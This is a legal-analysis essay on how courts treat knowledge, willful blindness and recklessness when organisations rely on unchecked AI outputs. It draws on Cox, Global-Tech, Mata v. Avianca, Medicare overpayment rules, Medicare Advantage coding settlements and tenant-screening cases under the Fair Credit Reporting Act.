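All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable, but they gave different reasons. The seven in the majority held that a service provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. Knowing that a customer will infringe and failing to stop them is not enough.

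Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, would have continued to allow liability for aiding and abetting, under which specific knowledge can be evidence of intent. She thought Cox's knowledge wasn't specific enough, because a notice identified a connection but not the person using it. She compared this with a 2025 case in which Mexico sued American gun manufacturers. The manufacturers knew that some dealers were selling guns illegally, but Mexico had not plausibly alleged that they knew which dealers.

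The decision is a large change within copyright law. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) describes it as upending decades of lower-court decisions that accepted theories based on knowledge. Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) is slightly more cautious, saying the majority "seemingly" rejected the older test of knowledge plus a material contribution. The decision did not rewrite the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, so *Viacom*'s reading of the Act's wording may survive, but a safe harbor is less useful to a provider that no longer faces the liability it protects against. Because the case was not about trademarks, the decision did not directly overrule *Tiffany*.

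Cox no longer has a reason to avoid reading the notices, since knowing what is in them can't by itself make it liable. It also has much less reason to act on them. Sotomayor gives the example of a customer who tells a provider that he needs a new connection because his last one was cut off for piracy. Under the majority's rule, the provider can sell him one without risk. Removing liability for knowledge solves the problem of deliberate ignorance, but it also lets companies ignore what they know.

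The screening company can't use this defense, because *Cox* concerned infringement by customers and the company is responsible for its own reports. An AI developer might invoke the decision if a customer used its model to infringe somebody's copyright. The developer would still have to answer the separate argument that it had copied the work itself, which the Court did not consider.

### When correcting an output creates knowledge

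Developers often learn about specific errors by trying to fix them. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explains that researchers regularly probe models for harmful answers to prevent them. In one example, ChatGPT 3.5 falsely stated that Lemley himself had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets, perhaps because he has written academic articles about them. ChatGPT 4.0 did not make the same accusation.

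The difficulty they raise is that human correction can create the knowledge that brings liability. Before anyone reviews the model's answers, the developer knows only that it sometimes invents crimes. Once an employee whose job is to review answers marks the accusation against Lemley as false, the law will generally impute that employee's knowledge to the company. If the model later repeats it to a user, a plaintiff can point to the employee's note. A developer that never reviewed the answers would have no such note in its files. (A complaint from the person accused can have a similar effect.)

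An error that a reviewer catches before anyone else sees it harms nobody, so review protects a deployer that corrects its reports before selling them. Review creates a risk only when the organization finds errors that it then releases anyway or can't reliably stop.

Developers are more exposed to this because a model composes a new answer each time. Training may make a false accusation rarer without eliminating it. Even so, a developer that honestly believed it had fixed the problem did not actually know that the model would repeat the accusation, and trying to correct it is evidence that the developer took the risk seriously. Its position gets worse if it tests the model again and finds that the accusation still appears in one answer out of fifty. The developer may therefore have a stronger incentive to avoid retesting than to avoid the original correction, even though retesting would show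 whether the correction worked. It could avoid this problem by blocking answers about the person concerned until it has a better fix.

Henderson and colleagues oppose both broad immunity and broad liability for developers, and want courts to consider which technical designs their rulings encourage. That seems right here. Treating every correction as an admission about all later outputs would penalize developers for using one of the main methods of making models more accurate, but if courts ignored corrections altogether, a developer could learn that its model was defaming someone and do nothing.

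### Medicare's duty to return overpayments

A law can also make a duty depend on what an organization discovers and give it time to investigate. The rules of Medicare, the American public health insurance program for older and disabled people, do this for money the program has paid by mistake.

Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to choose billing codes. It audits 500 of its 100,000 Medicare claims and finds that Medicare overpaid ten of them by an average of $150. The clinic can identify only $1,500 in overpayments, but the sample suggests a total of about $300,000. Unlike the screening company, the clinic can repair much of the damage without finding every bad claim, by repaying an estimated sum.

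The current rule, in eCFR's *Requirements for reporting and returning of overpayments*, allows for this. A provider that calculates the amount by sampling must describe its method when it reports the overpayment. It must normally report and return the money within 60 days of identifying the overpayment, or by the date a corresponding cost report is due, if that is later. The duty covers overpayments the provider identifies within six years of receiving them. Money it keeps past the deadline becomes an "obligation" under the False Claims Act, so knowingly keeping it can lead to triple damages under that Act.

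Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for reporting and returning of overpayments* (2023), a provider had "identified" an overpayment if it had discovered it, or should have through "reasonable diligence". According to McDermott's *New Year Rings in Material Changes to Medicare Overpayment Rule* (2024), the agency that runs Medicare interpreted reasonable diligence to include proactive compliance work and investigations of credible information, and suggested a six-month benchmark for the investigations. A federal district court then held, in a case about the parallel rule for private Medicare plans, that the standard unlawfully imposed False Claims Act liability for mere negligence.

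Since January 1, 2025, a provider has identified an overpayment only when it "knowingly" receives or keeps one. The word has the same meaning as in the False Claims Act, so it covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as well as actual knowledge. The 60-day period for reporting and returning an overpayment can also now start before the provider has calculated the amount.

The rule suspends the deadline if a provider has identified one overpayment and is conducting a timely, good-faith investigation into others with the same or a similar cause. The suspension ends when the provider finishes the investigation and calculates the total, or 180 days after it identified the first overpayment, whichever is earlier. Including the 60 days, a clinic that started investigating immediately would have at most about 240 days. There is no fixed limit on how long a provider can take to establish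 whether the first overpayment exists. McDermott quotes the agency's statement that, for a provider actively investigating a possible overpayment, the 60 days start only when it has actual knowledge.

McDermott objects to the 180-day limit because, it argues, an organization still investigating in good faith is neither reckless nor deliberately ignorant, so the agency may have had no authority to treat it as either. This is a reasonable reading of "knowingly", but a limit stops a provider from keeping an investigation open indefinitely while it holds public money.

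The agency also said that the suspension does not create an independent duty to look for related overpayments. The clinic would still be unwise to return $1,500 and close the file, because its own audit indicates about $298,500 more in overpayments, and ignoring that estimate could easily look like reckless disregard.

The 60-day deadline gives a provider that already suspects a problem a reason to investigate. If it does, the 60 days begin when it actually knows about the overpayment, but if it deliberately ignores the problem, they begin on the date it did so. The deadline may then pass before anyone at the provider admits there was an overpayment.

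The 2025 change weakened the case for routine audits. Under the old standard, a clinic that never sampled its claims could be at fault for failing to find overpayments that reasonable diligence would have revealed. Under the new one, if the clinic has had no warning signs, it has probably not identified any overpayments. A clinic that reviews its charts for charges it forgot to bill but never for overcharges is in a weaker position, because it has chosen which errors to look for.

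## Willful blindness and the decision not to check

A clinic that searches its charts only for charges it forgot to bill will rarely find an overcharge. If a court still treats the clinic as knowing about its overcharges, the court will probably rely on willful blindness or a similar standard, such as deliberate ignorance under the False Claims Act.

### A car trunk and a deep fryer

American courts developed the doctrine largely in drug cases. In *United States v. Jewell* (Browning, 1976), a stranger in a Tijuana bar offered two friends $100 to drive a car to Los Angeles. One refused because the offer didn't sound right. The other, Charles Jewell, looked in the glove box, under the front seat and in the trunk, where he noticed an odd "void" but did not investigate it. Customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment.

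Jewell testified that he hadn't known about the drugs. The trial judge told the jury that it could still convict him if his ignorance came entirely from a "conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth". The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the conviction. Judge Browning reasoned that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are less than certain about. He also worried that if a lack of positive knowledge were a defense, drug traffickers would exploit it, because many couriers could truthfully testify that they had no such knowledge of their cargo.

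Four judges dissented in an opinion by Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court. Kennedy imagined a child whose mother gives him a gift-wrapped package on vacation in Mexico. The child may intend to carry it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he is aware of a high probability that it contains drugs. The jury instruction left out that requirement. It also failed to protect a defendant who actually believed the car contained no drugs. The Ninth Circuit's current model instruction, *4.9 Deliberate Ignorance*, fixes both problems and also bars convicting defendants who were merely careless or foolish.

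The U.S. Supreme Court applied the doctrine to a civil patent case in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, wanted to supply deep fryers to an American company. It copied everything but the cosmetic features of a fryer made by the French firm SEB. It had bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no U.S. patent markings. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for patents but did not tell him that the design was a copy. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the fryer. The Court could think of no motive for hiding the copying from him except to create "plausible deniability", and it upheld the judgment against Pentalpha by eight votes to one.

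The lower court had asked only whether Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk. The Supreme Court required both a belief that a fact is highly probable and deliberate action to avoid learning it. This test is stricter because a known risk may be far from highly probable, and a person can disregard a risk without trying to stay ignorant of it.

Recklessness requires only awareness of a substantial risk, and negligence doesn't require even that. At the tenant-screening company, 2% of reports are wrong, so a manager who sells an ordinary report without checking it thinks it is probably right. She therefore can't be willfully blind to its falsity, even if she refuses to check, but she might still be reckless.

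She could still be willfully blind to a different fact. If the company advertises 99.9% accuracy, and she is nearly sure the true figure is lower and cancels the audit that would show it, she has probably blinded herself to the fact that the advertisement is false. She has probably also blinded herself to errors in reports from the county whose records have no dates of birth, where six of the ten audited reports were wrong, if a court accepts 60% as a high probability.

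Willful blindness can substitute for knowledge, but not for intent. As Just Security explains, aiding and abetting a crime generally requires an intention to help it succeed. A developer doesn't form that intention merely by avoiding learning what its customers do with its model.

### The equal-culpability argument

The traditional justification for the doctrine is Browning's claim that the willfully blind are as guilty as those who know. That claim depends on several premises, all of which philosophers and legal scholars have disputed.

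The argument begins with the idea that someone who thinks a fact highly probable is almost in the position of someone who knows it, since hardly anyone is ever certain. Kennedy, who dissented in *Jewell*, dissented again 35 years later in *Global-Tech*, objecting that a person can recognize a high probability that a product infringes a patent and still conclude that it doesn't. A further difficulty is that someone with the same suspicion but no way to check it is usually only reckless, so avoiding the check must add something to the blame.

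The next premise is that avoiding the truth adds enough blame to make up the difference, but that may depend on why the person avoided it. Kennedy compared a defense lawyer who knowingly presents a client's perjury with one who avoids finding out whether the client is lying. He thought it far from obvious that they were equally guilty, and cited work by Deborah Hellman and David Luban on contrived ignorance. The second lawyer may have a respectable reason for not asking, because her job is to defend the client.

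The argument also tends to assume that the willfully blind person would have gone ahead even if they had known. This is true of someone who deliberately stays ignorant to provide cover for a plan they have already made. Luban contrasts such people with those who hide from an unwelcome fact and might have stopped if they had faced it. The screening company could easily be of the second kind. A manager who had seen Maria Lopez's real court file would probably have corrected the report, since one correction costs almost nothing.

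Finally, the argument holds only if equal blame justifies treating people as if they had the same state of mind. Kennedy rejected this premise in both dissents, arguing that if a statute requires knowledge, a court has no authority to substitute something it considers just as bad. Douglas Husak and Craig Callender made a similar point in a 1994 article that Kennedy cited. They connected the problem to the principle of legality, the rule that courts may punish only what the law already prohibits. This objection does not apply when a legislature includes deliberate ignorance in the statute, as Congress did in the False Claims Act.

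The philosopher Alexander Sarch defends a narrower claim, that willful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge when the person has breached a serious enough duty to inform themselves. This test seems to suit companies better than asking whether they had bad motives. A firm that sells reports about strangers' legal histories, for example, has a strong duty to check them.

Equal culpability matters less in civil cases, where the main purpose usually isn't to punish people in proportion to their guilt. Browning's practical worry is a better reason for the doctrine in those cases, because without it any organization could create a defense by arranging not to know. That reason applies whatever the organization's motives, and the Ninth Circuit does not require prosecutors to prove that a defendant stayed ignorant in order to have a defense.

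### Five ways of not checking

Suppose first that nobody at the screening company has ever thought about accuracy. The managers bought the system, landlords pay for the reports, and no one has complained. The company may well be negligent, but it isn't willfully blind, because nobody there believes that anything in the reports is probably false. Awkwardly, this gives the most thoughtless company the best defense. But a large company will find it hard to prove that nobody thought about accuracy, because juries infer beliefs from circumstances and emails about errors tend to turn up.

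A harder case is a company that suspects errors but declines a cheap test. Suppose an analyst shows a manager the audit of the county whose records have no dates of birth and proposes the $8,000 check of its reports, and the manager says no. That refusal could count as a deliberate action or only as a failure to act.

*Global-Tech* requires "active efforts" to avoid knowledge, which suggests that declining to check might not be enough to count as willful blindness. But the U.S. Supreme Court listed two appeals court decisions as compatible with its test, one that covered defendants who intentionally failed to investigate and another that used the phrase "active indifference to the truth". The defendant in *United States v. Jewell* avoided knowledge mostly by not looking inside a hidden compartment in the car he was driving. Courts therefore can't be requiring a physical act such as shredding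 a document.

The most sensible line is between failing to look and deciding not to look. An omission becomes deliberate when a person already believes the fact is highly probable, understands that a particular available check would probably settle the question, and turns it down without an ordinary reason such as cost or delay. In *United States v. Heredia* (2007), the Ninth Circuit said that a jury could have been told to find that a driver had not acted deliberately if safety concerns explained her failure to investigate. The manager could similarly cite a budget. That explanation would be believable if the check cost $398,000, but much less so if it cost $8,000.

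The manager must also be the one with the suspicion. If the analyst never explained what the audit found, and the manager canceled the test as a routine saving, then only the analyst had the suspicion. The First Circuit refused to let juries find a bank willful by combining several employees' innocent knowledge, and the same reasoning should prevent a plaintiff from combining the analyst's suspicion with the manager's decision to cancel.

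Suppose the company has learned that four-fifths of its 1,000 lowest-scoring reports are false, and it then turns off the system's confidence scores. Doing so is plainly an action, but the belief requirement is harder to apply. While employees could see the scores, they had good reason to think that each of those reports was false. Without the scores, they can't tell those reports from the rest, and the chance that any given report is false falls back to 2%. On a literal reading, the company escapes the test by removing the information that would have met the belief requirement.

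Courts should instead consider what the managers believed when they turned off the confidence scores. A courier firm that knew its red-tagged cars almost always carried drugs wouldn't become innocent by removing the tags. But no court seems to have applied *Global-Tech* in quite this way, and the company may have had a legitimate reason for hiding the scores. Many systems report 90% confidence in answers that are right far less than 90% of the time, and employees may judge answers better without scores that the company has tested and found useless.

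The clearest case of willful blindness is usually an instruction not to open flagged outputs. Kennedy's classic example, in *Jewell*, was an innkeeper who arranges never to enter the back room where he believes his guests are gambling. A manager who tells staff to sell flagged reports unopened does much the same, if the flags are reliable. If only one flagged report in five is false, as with the checking program described earlier, the belief requirement isn't met, though selling all of them unread would be good evidence of recklessness. The instruction would be harmless if the company withheld every flagged report from sale.

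The last company asks its vendor whether the system is accurate and accepts the vendor's assurance. If its managers honestly believe the answer, they aren't willfully blind, even if they were naive. But a company can lose this defense by withholding information from whoever gives the assurance. In *Global-Tech*, a lawyer's letter to Pentalpha became evidence against the company because of what it had kept from him. A screening company that asks for a general assurance while concealing its audit of the county has done something very similar.

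### Skipping a standard test

Perrier argues that refusing a cheap and accurate test is evidence of willful blindness. His examples include disabling a search index that contains incriminating data, filtering out alerts from a good compliance model, and refusing to run a simple cross-validation test, which checks a model on data held back from its training.

The cost and reliability of a test are relevant to avoidance. When a query takes seconds and is nearly always right, a company has few innocent reasons for refusing to run it. But neither factor shows whether the company suspected anything. A company could easily test its system for thousands of faults that no one there has ever thought of, and skipping those tests isn't avoiding the truth. Perrier also joins his two conditions, low cost and high reliability, with "and/or". If low cost alone were enough, a company might look guilty for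 refusing a quick but useless test.

His two worked examples avoid the difficulty. In one, a regulator tells a financial firm that certain transaction patterns strongly indicate sanctions evasion, and a senior manager orders staff not to run any new searches until the next audit. In the other, a data scientist notices signs of a serious side effect in a drug trial, and her manager tells her not to start "chasing statistical ghosts". Almost any version of the doctrine would treat these as strong cases, because each company had a specific warning and a manager ordered staff not to follow it up.

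Elsewhere in the same article, Perrier labels similar omissions differently. A company that never runs a routine bias audit on its hiring software has constructive knowledge, while one that deploys a high-stakes system without any validation shows signs of recklessness. The different labels make sense only if the cases differ in something besides the missing test, and the obvious candidate is what the company believed.

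Skipping a standard test should therefore count as evidence of avoidance once a plaintiff has shown suspicion by other means. The omission can sometimes help show suspicion too. If the screening company runs the same accuracy test on every product except the one that has drawn complaints, a jury could reasonably infer that somebody expected a bad result. A jury would more naturally infer carelessness if the company tested none of its products.

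### Conscious avoidance in *Mata v. Avianca*

A federal judge applied a very similar test to two lawyers who had relied on ChatGPT. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart hit his knee during a flight. His lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a brief, and it invented several court decisions. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practice in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the brief on March 1, 2023. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers said they couldn't find most of the cases. In April the judge ordered LoDuca to produce them, and the two lawyers submitted excerpts that ChatGPT had written. They didn't admit what had happened until May 25.

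In the *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023), the judge had to find subjective bad faith, which is more than unreasonable conduct, because he had raised the question of sanctions himself. He allowed conscious avoidance to count as the necessary knowledge. This test was met if the lawyers were aware that a fact was highly probable and consciously avoided confirming it, unless they actually believed the fact was false.

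Schwartz clearly met this test by the April submission. He had looked for one of the decisions, *Varghese*, and couldn't find it. He had also read Avianca's brief and understood that the judge couldn't find the cases either. He testified that he had thought *Varghese* might be unpublished or hard to access. Judge Castel wrote that "poor and sloppy research" would only have been unreasonable, but that Schwartz knew facts that made it highly probable that two of the decisions didn't exist. The specific findings of bad faith against him concern his conduct after those warnings, including his misleading explanations, rather than his original decision to trust ChatGPT.

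The finding against LoDuca is harder to fit into the doctrine. He hadn't used ChatGPT, and he testified that it had never crossed his mind that the cases were fake. He had read none of them, and he had forwarded Avianca's brief to Schwartz without reading it. Castel found that he had consciously avoided the facts, and that signing the March brief without any inquiry was already bad faith. LoDuca had also lied to the court about going on vacation, which probably counted against him.

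It is difficult to see what made LoDuca aware in March that the cases were probably fake, although he knew that Schwartz had little experience of federal law. The finding is easier to understand because court rules require a lawyer to make a reasonable inquiry before signing. Someone who signs a statement implying that he has checked, when he knows he has checked nothing, has been dishonest about the checking. Many companies make no such statement about their AI outputs, so the case is weak authority for treating every unread output as willful blindness. It is stronger authority against nominal review, where an employee certifies outputs that nobody has examined.

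According to the order, Schwartz eventually asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that the case existed and was available in the main legal databases. Asking ChatGPT about a case it had invented was a weak check, and a search of one of those databases would have settled the matter. Schwartz also knew that he could use a citation to look up a decision on free websites.

Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm. He assessed each lawyer's knowledge separately. The firm was liable under a rule that normally makes law firms jointly responsible for their lawyers' violations, so nobody had to prove what the firm knew. He said the record would have looked "quite different" if the lawyers had admitted what they had done soon after the first warnings. Courts have since sanctioned many other lawyers for citing invented cases.

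### Looking only for errors that pay

Large organizations are more likely to check only for the errors that cost them money than to check nothing at all. Health insurers have faced a series of False Claims Act cases over such selective reviews.

The cases concern Medicare Advantage, under which the government pays private insurers to cover people who would otherwise use traditional Medicare. An insurer receives a fixed monthly sum for each member, which is larger for members with more serious diagnoses. According to the Justice Department's *AIDS Healthcare Foundation Agrees to Pay $1.44M* (2026), the diagnosis codes that insurers submit must be supported by medical records and truthful to the best of the insurer's knowledge, information and belief.

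Suppose a doctor has reported that a member has diabetes and heart failure. The insurer hires a coder to read the member's chart, and the coder finds support for diabetes and kidney disease. In a one-way review, the insurer adds the kidney disease, collects more money, and leaves the heart failure code alone, even though the chart doesn't support it. A two-way review would also question the heart failure code and might lead to a repayment.

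The Justice Department's *Aetna Agrees to Pay $117.7 Million to Resolve Allegations*, from March 2026, alleges that for the 2015 payment year Aetna had coders identify every condition that patients' charts supported, used the results to claim additional payments, and ignored results that revealed overpayments. It attributes $106.2 million of the settlement to these chart reviews.

If this account is right, this was hardly a case of willful blindness, because Aetna already had the information and only had to compare two lists. Aetna might have replied that another doctor's chart could support a code missing from the first chart. That would reduce its knowledge to a strong suspicion, and the question would then be why it didn't check the other chart.

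An insurer could stay more ignorant by telling coders to look only for new diagnoses and never showing them the codes it had already submitted. No employee would then see a discrepancy, so a plaintiff would struggle to prove under *Global-Tech* that anyone believed a particular code was probably false. Deliberate ignorance would be easier to prove under the False Claims Act, which sets a lower threshold of substantial risk.

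In *Swoben v. United Healthcare* (2016), the Ninth Circuit reasoned that insurers that deliberately design their reviews to avoid finding bad codes can't honestly certify that their data are accurate to the best of their knowledge. The court was deciding whether a whistleblower's lawsuit could proceed, so it took his allegations as true and did not find that any insurer had done this.

The remaining $11.5 million of Aetna's settlement concerned diagnoses of morbid obesity in members whose recorded body mass index was inconsistent with that diagnosis. A computer could find these errors by comparing two numbers in the same file, which is about as close as a real dispute comes to Perrier's cheap and reliable test. Aetna allegedly both submitted the codes and failed to delete them. A former Aetna coding auditor brought the lawsuit and will receive about $2 million.

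Other organizations have settled broader allegations about inaccurate diagnosis codes. In October 2026 the AIDS Healthcare Foundation agreed to pay $1.44 million. Independence Blue Cross, a Philadelphia insurer, agreed to pay $22.5 million over codes it allegedly failed to withdraw between 2017 and 2021 (Gleeson, 2026, *Independence Blue Cross to pay $22.5M in Medicare Advantage inaccurate diagnoses allegations*). Earlier, Cigna agreed to pay $172 million (Justice Department, *Cigna Group to Pay $172 Million to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*), and Independent Health agreed to pay up to $98 million (Justice Department, *Medicare Advantage Provider Independent Health to Pay Up To $98M*).

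These payments are weak evidence of what the law requires. The Justice Department states that the claims against Aetna are only allegations and that no one has determined liability. A company facing triple damages may settle a case it would probably win. But the settlements show that a one-way review can be expensive even if no court decides what the insurer knew.

Aetna's alleged reviews relied on human coders, and an insurer could argue that looking for unsupported codes takes them extra time. That argument is much weaker for software, because once a program has extracted every diagnosis that a chart supports, comparing those diagnoses with the submitted codes to find both missing and unsupported ones takes almost no extra work. An insurer that wants only the missing codes has to configure the program to leave out the unsupported ones, and a whistleblower can copy that configuration.

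## Reckless disregard for whether an output is true

Most organizations that don't check their AI outputs don't suspect a specific problem, unlike an insurer that configures its software to leave out unsupported codes. A plaintiff who has to prove a guilty state of mind will therefore usually argue reckless disregard rather than willful blindness.

### A risk someone noticed and a risk anyone would notice

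Some laws use a subjective test for recklessness, under which a company is reckless only if somebody there was aware of the risk. Others use an objective test, under which an obvious enough risk counts even if nobody noticed it. Suppose a manager at the tenant-screening company realizes that the software is matching people by name alone in the county whose records lack dates of birth. If she sells the reports anyway, she is reckless under either test. If she never notices the problem, she is reckless only under the objective test, and only if the risk was obvious enough.

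This makes the objective test look harsher, but it can also protect a company that acted in bad faith. The leading example is Justice Souter's opinion in *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007). The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires insurers to notify customers whom they charge more because of a credit report. Safeco sent no notices to new customers, reasoning that a first quote can't be an "increase". The U.S. Supreme Court held that Safeco had misread the Act, and that a "willful" violation includes a reckless one, which it defined objectively as running an "unjustifiably high risk" of breaking the law. But it found that Safeco had not been reckless, because the text was unclear, a trial judge had agreed with Safeco's reading, and neither the appeals courts nor the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had given authoritative guidance against it. The Court added in a footnote that evidence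 of bad faith would not have changed this, because a company that follows a reasonable reading is not reckless, whatever it privately intended.

In *Supervalu*, the Court refused to extend this protection to the False Claims Act, where a defendant's own beliefs matter. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Addresses Scope of False Claims Act's Knowledge Requirement* (2023), the Court warned judges not to treat *Safeco* as a source of general rules, since *Safeco* interpreted a different word in a different statute. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. ex rel. Sheldon v. Allergan Sales LLC* records that the Fourth Circuit, reconsidering a case in light of *Supervalu*, found that a whistleblower had adequately alleged scienter against a drug company.

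Gillespie (2025), in *Reckless Abandon*, notes that in a *Supervalu* footnote, the Court declined to decide whether failing to notice an obvious risk can also count as recklessness under the False Claims Act. The opinion also leaves open whether a company acts knowingly if it picks the most aggressive of three possible readings of a rule, sincerely thinking it reasonable, and a court later rejects that reading. Justice Kavanaugh raised this question at the hearing, as Elberg recalls in *Supreme Court maintains focus on defendant's subjective beliefs in False Claims Act cases*.

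The two cases give companies different incentives to write down their doubts. Suppose a billing manager emails a colleague that she isn't sure the rules allow a certain charge. Under *Safeco*, the email neither hurts nor helps the company if its reading of the rules was reasonable, because its state of mind is irrelevant. Under *Supervalu*, the email is evidence of the company's state of mind. If the company then took advice and recorded why it thought the charge was allowed, that record supports its claim to have believed this honestly. If nobody replied, the email suggests that the company knew the risk and took it. So *Supervalu* gives a company more reason to record its doubts if it intends to resolve them, and more reason to keep them out of writing if it intends to ignore them, though employees can still testify about what they said.

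SuperValu itself shows that proving knowledge may not be enough to win. After the case went back to the trial court, the whistleblowers argued that the company had been told its discount prices were its "usual and customary" prices and had tried to hide them from regulators (JD Supra, *SuperValu*). In March 2025 a jury found that the company had knowingly submitted false claims, but SuperValu won because the jury also found that the claims had caused the government no damages (Lindsay, Yoon and colleagues, 2025, *The Verdict Is In*). The judge refused a new trial that November (Bloomberg Law, 2025, *SuperValu Stops Whistleblowers' Bid for New Trial in Fraud Case*), and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc* (2026) lists an appeal as pending.

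### The screening company under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

*Safeco* was about a doubtful reading of a statute, but the screening company's problem is factual, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act plainly requires it to "follow reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". To hold the company liable for a false report, an applicant has to show that its procedures were unreasonable. What she can recover depends on whether the violation was negligent or willful.

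If the violation was negligent, she can recover her actual losses and her lawyer's fees. If it was willful, which includes reckless, she can instead recover statutory damages of between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss, and a court may add punitive damages. The difference is large for a company that does a little harm to many people. Many of the 2,000 applicants with false reports will never learn why a landlord turned them down, and few could prove their losses. If all 2,000 sued together and proved recklessness, they could recover between $200,000 and $2 million before any punitive damages. A bill in the House of Representatives would abolish punitive damages under the Act and cap statutory damages, according to an opposition letter from 38 advocacy groups (Check My Ads, 2026).

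*McIntyre v. RentGrow, Inc* (Selya, 2022) tested the line between the two tiers. RentGrow sells tenant-screening reports that include court records from an outside vendor. A woman looking for an apartment in Philadelphia complained that her report listed an eviction case and a judgment but omitted that the landlord had withdrawn the case and that she had paid the judgment. RentGrow knew little about how its vendor collected or checked the records, and it never spot-checked them against court files. Over two years, consumers disputed 6,194 of its 272,893 reports containing civil court records, or about 2.3%. Of the 2,953 disputes about evictions, around 85% led to some change in the report.

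The First Circuit thought a jury could find these procedures unreasonable, but McIntyre's negligence claim failed because she hadn't proved any actual losses. The court held that she hadn't shown recklessness either. When compliance depends on facts rather than on the meaning of a statute, the court asks whether the company disregarded facts that made it obvious it was running an unjustifiably high risk of breaking the law. RentGrow had compared samples of its vendor's data with competitors' data and found its own vendor the most reliable. It also filtered out nearly a quarter of the records it received and responded promptly to McIntyre's dispute. McIntyre relied on a regulator's bulletin that criticized companies for failing to audit their suppliers, but the court found four short paragraphs too vague to count as a clear warning. The court did not decide whether a 2.3% dispute rate could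 itself show recklessness, because her lawyers had not developed that argument on appeal.

The test concerns the risk of breaking the law, not the risk that a given report is wrong. An error rate of 2% might reflect poor procedures, or it might be the lowest rate anyone can achieve with messy court records. This suggests that the screening company is probably not reckless when it sells an ordinary unchecked report, provided it chose its system with some care.

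For the county without dates of birth, however, the audit gave the company the kind of warning that the trial judge in *McIntyre* had looked for and not found. The roughly 1,200 false reports a year from that county would mean statutory damages of $120,000 to $1.2 million, while checking the county's reports would cost $8,000. Even without the audit, the company might be found reckless under an objective test if anyone who thought about matching people by name alone would have seen the danger. Avoiding audits therefore protects a company less under an objective test than under a subjective one.

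RentGrow was a defendant again in *Swafford v. RentGrow*, which a federal judge in Boston partly decided in June 2026. Michigan's highest court had set aside Kobeay Swafford's murder conviction in 2009, but state databases were never corrected, and RentGrow twice told landlords that he was a convicted murderer. *Judge revives FCRA claim over false tenant screening report* (Berkman, 2026) describes how RentGrow prepared each report. Before the first, an analyst looked Swafford up in two official databases, and both were wrong. Swafford then sent RentGrow certified copies of the orders dismissing the charges. RentGrow rechecked the docket and called the court clerk, who wrongly confirmed the conviction. For the second report, RentGrow seems to have passed on its vendor's data without checking it.

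Both reports contained the same false conviction from the same vendor. The judge threw out the claim over the first report because RentGrow had verified the vendor's information, but she sent the negligence claim over the second to trial because nobody had checked the conviction that time. She also allowed a negligence claim over the way RentGrow handled the dispute. The papers Swafford sent contained several red flags, and it was odd for a man supposedly serving a life sentence to be looking for an apartment.

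But Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Consumer protection* (2026) reports that every claim of willfulness failed. That result is generous to RentGrow, which had the dismissal orders in its files by the time of the second report. It suggests that under this Act, checking mostly protects a company against negligence claims, and that recklessness is hard to prove even with clear warnings.

A company can also avoid liability when a good check misses an error. In the same month, the Eighth Circuit ruled for a company that had searched a court website by a man's full name and date of birth and found a speeding conviction that belonged to his twin brother (Orrick, *Eighth Circuit affirms consumer reporting agency's reliance on court website as reasonable*, 2026).

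Regulators have been stricter than the courts. The FTC has told companies that it is illegal to resell vendors' data without a suitable process for assessing its accuracy. In July 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) accused RentGrow of listing the same conviction or eviction several times, which made applicants' records look longer than they were. In one disputed report, six numbered records were really two. The complaint alleges that RentGrow knew about the duplicates and had received disputes about inaccurate and misleading reporting since at least 2018, but routinely classed complaints about duplicates as "invalid" and changed nothing until the FTC began to investigate. If the allegations are true, RentGrow knew about the problem and did not merely miss an obvious risk. RentGrow will pay $2.25 million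 to settle, according to the FTC (2026).

### From a suggested code to a Medicare claim

AI-assisted medical billing raises the same questions under the False Claims Act, where subjective awareness matters more. Suppose a doctor sees a patient with a cough and dictates a note. An AI system reads the note and suggests the code for a longer, more complex visit, with a confidence score of 91%. A human coder can accept, change or reject the suggestion, though some clinics let the software submit high-scoring codes automatically. Billing software then checks that the claim is complete and sends it to Medicare, which usually pays without seeing the note. If the note doesn't support the longer visit, the claim is false, but nobody outside the clinic is likely to notice.

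Common measures of success are weak evidence that an AI output is true. McGuireWoods, a law firm that advises health companies, notes that some vendors advertise "clean" claim rates above 98%, meaning that insurers and government programs accepted that share of claims without asking for corrections. A claim can be clean even if it bills for a longer visit than took place.

These errors may also tend to favor the clinic. Graves, in *Navigating the False Claims Act in the Age of AI*, warns that a model can learn which codes bring in more money and suggest them more often. Coders who depend on the software may also lose the skill to notice this. This is a plausible worry rather than a measured effect, but it gives a clinic a reason to compare its codes before and after it installs the system.

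Enforcers have concentrated on software that prompts doctors to add diagnoses. They have argued that such prompts replace a doctor's judgment, according to O'Melveny's *False Claims Act Enforcement Risks for Companies Using AI* (2026). In February 2026 the inspector general of the federal health department listed AI-generated prompts to doctors among potentially abusive and fraudulent practices. As an example of the argument in court, O'Melveny cites a 2020 case against Sutter Health. But the passage it quotes describes data mining and reminders from human coders, so the case offers little guidance on modern AI systems.

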